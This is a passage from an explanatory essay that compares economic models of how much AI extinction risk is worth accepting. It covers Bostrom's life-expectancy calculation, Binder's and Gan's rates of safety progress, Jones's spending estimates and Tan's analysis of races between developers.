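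The gap is so large because ordinary death is so much more common. It also depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify lower cut-offs. Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the cut-off. In Jones's infinite-wealth case, it falls to 3.1% without longer lives (at a risk aversion of 2) but rises to 91% with them, because future generations would live longer too.

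Jones's comparison, like the others, needs a baseline. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends an earlier part of Jones's paper, in which society can run a risky AI for some years and then switch it off. Jones assumed that growth would stop when the AI did, but Houlden allows the economy to grow without it, which generally reduces how long the AI is worth running. Pausing to make the AI safer can also increase welfare, for example when people care enough about the future.

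### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom's simplest calculation tolerates far more danger than any of these. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

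Nearly all of that figure comes from curing ageing. If superintelligence did nothing about ageing or disease and only removed 80% of the engineered risk in the worked example, the yearly chance of death would fall from 2.5%, equivalent to 40 more years of life, to 2.436%. The highest acceptable risk would then be 2.6% instead of 97%, or 1.8% with dispersal. The calculation also counts only people who already exist, so the loss from extinction is at most the remaining years of about eight billion lives. Bostrom points out that a 2003 paper of his reached a very different result because it also counted future generations. It concluded that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

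Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a risk of 97%. When the paper allows for waiting, the best moment to launch comes when AI's risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If m₁ were zero, this would be Binder's formula with everyday deaths in place of existential risk. The substitution has a large effect. With k at 10%, Bostrom's formula gives an acceptable risk of 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's example. Starting from a risk of 50%, people should wait about nine years on Bostrom's figures and 39 on Binder's.

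The result also depends on what medicine could do without superintelligence. If other treatments halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would drop from 19% to about 10%, and the best delay would grow from nine years to nearly 16. Bostrom adds that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years anyway, it might make sense to spend 50 years making AI safe, since most of them would live to see the launch. In this model, ordinary medical progress reduces how much AI adds, as dispersal does in the worked example.

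In the more detailed versions of the model, the extra delay is smaller. Bostrom assumes that safety research moves fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can first test it, and then slows down. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and pause there for a few months or years. The pause should be shorter if near-superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous in the meantime, but even doubling the death rate would shorten it only modestly. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent.

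In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. Häggström cares about future generations, as Bostrom did in earlier work, and thinks that leaving them for a later paper lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions of this one. Häggström also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. The article cites no survey on this, but Bostrom has no such evidence either and infers people's interests mostly from how long and how well they would live.

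Häggström also objects that a few companies would be making this choice for everyone, whereas a patient chooses whether to have risky surgery. This objection would remain even if Bostrom's numbers were right. Häggström would require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, although he acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

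Hendrycks and colleagues demand that the risk of losing control be negligible. Suppose that means 1 in 10,000. In the extended version of Binder's model, with the worked example's engineered risk and no dispersal, waiting for AI risk to fall that low would be worthwhile only if a year of research removed more than 99% of the risk that remained. If natural disasters were the only other danger, waiting would be worthwhile even if research removed less than 1% a year. Demanding negligible risk therefore makes sense in this model if AI has little to protect humanity from, or if safety improves very quickly. Otherwise the demand needs a different justification, such as Häggström's argument about consent.

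### How fast does safety improve?

All these answers depend on k, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what this means for a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and also that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, since a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

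Gan's scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, developers take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Without any new safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they devoted all of a company's computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and all of them just over 17 months.

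The deadline allows 30 months, so this seems feasible. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of nothing but safety research would not be enough, and no rule would make it possible to keep both promises.

Gan also constructs a plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety alone and then follows its original development path. Its computing power keeps growing during that year, so development that would have used half of it a year earlier now uses only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers receive no service until development is complete, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

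The 75% is a judgement that many experts would reject, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Gan also inferred the rate of safety progress, choosing it so that a year's pause would lower the 75% to the 40% that the AI Futures Project expects from strict regulation. At that rate, each month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of the remaining danger, or about 64% in a year. The next table compares this rate with the others in this section, using the worked example's engineered risk.

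| Source of the rate | AI risk removed by a year of research | Acceptable AI risk without dispersal | With dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's first year | 2% of it | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Binder's example | 10% of it | 0.64% | 0.45% |
| Gan's scenario | 64% of it | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The acceptable risk varies about fiftyfold with the rate of safety progress, while dispersal changes it by less than a third. Anyone using such a model to choose a launch date should therefore focus on estimating how quickly research is making AI safer. Bostrom suggests deciding as evidence comes in instead of fixing a date in advance, launching early if a system keeps passing its safety tests and waiting if it keeps failing. This works only if the tests can detect the danger and the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

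Gan's model is also more realistic about AI's own risk than Binder's, which places all of it at the launch. In Gan's scenario, half of the danger comes from each month of operating a capable system and half from advancing to a stronger one. Slowing down without learning anything would increase the risk from operation and leave the risk from advancing unchanged.

Governments can also spend money to reduce AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes a risk between 0 and 2% and tries millions of combinations of assumptions about how much spending would reduce it. The best level of spending averages about 8% of GDP, even for people who care only about themselves. In a third of the cases, though, it is zero, either because the risk is small or because spending does little to lower it. Gan's regulator faces the same uncertainty.

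### More than one developer

Binder, Jones and Bostrom calculate what a single decision-maker should do. Gan includes a rival, but models it only as a fixed deadline. In reality, several companies and governments are developing AI, and each has to guess what the others will do.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how competition can defeat the case for waiting. Suppose two companies each have a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and each expects the other to launch if it holds back. Both face the same 10% risk whichever one launches, so only the prize for being first affects their decisions. A worse catastrophe wouldn't deter either company, and it would widen the range of situations in which they launch even though the expected result is bad for both. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

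The cancellation depends on the strong assumptions that the loser of the race gets almost nothing and that the rival's launch is as dangerous as one's own. If holding back would delay the first launch by a year, or if the rival were more careful, the danger would no longer cancel. Tan's model starts with the race already under way, but Tan also describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can be stable before a race begins if both sides fear a catastrophe more than they want the advantage of being first.

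Competitors may also disagree about how long to wait because they face different background risks. A government that puts its own chance of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year would, by Binder's formula with k at 10%, launch once AI risk fell to 9%. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1%, the right threshold is still 1%. This difference can make safety research backfire. If researchers published a technique that cut AI's risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately instead of waiting about three years. Humanity would face the 8% risk sooner, although it would have done better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

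One remedy Tan proposes is to make a developer liable for the harm its system causes, up to the full loss to both sides. The other is to share the winnings, so that coming second is no longer a disaster. Liability could deter developers from risking accidents that the courts would survive, but it is hard to see how it would deter a developer who expects either to win everything or to die. Sharing the winnings doesn't have this weakness, though a government would have to trust its rival to hand over a share after winning.

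A company that launches a month before an equally capable rival brings AI's protection forward by only a month. In the worked example, without dispersal, that month reduces engineered risk by about 0.005 percentage points. If hurrying to be first raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about 1 in 19,000, humanity would be safer if the company waited.
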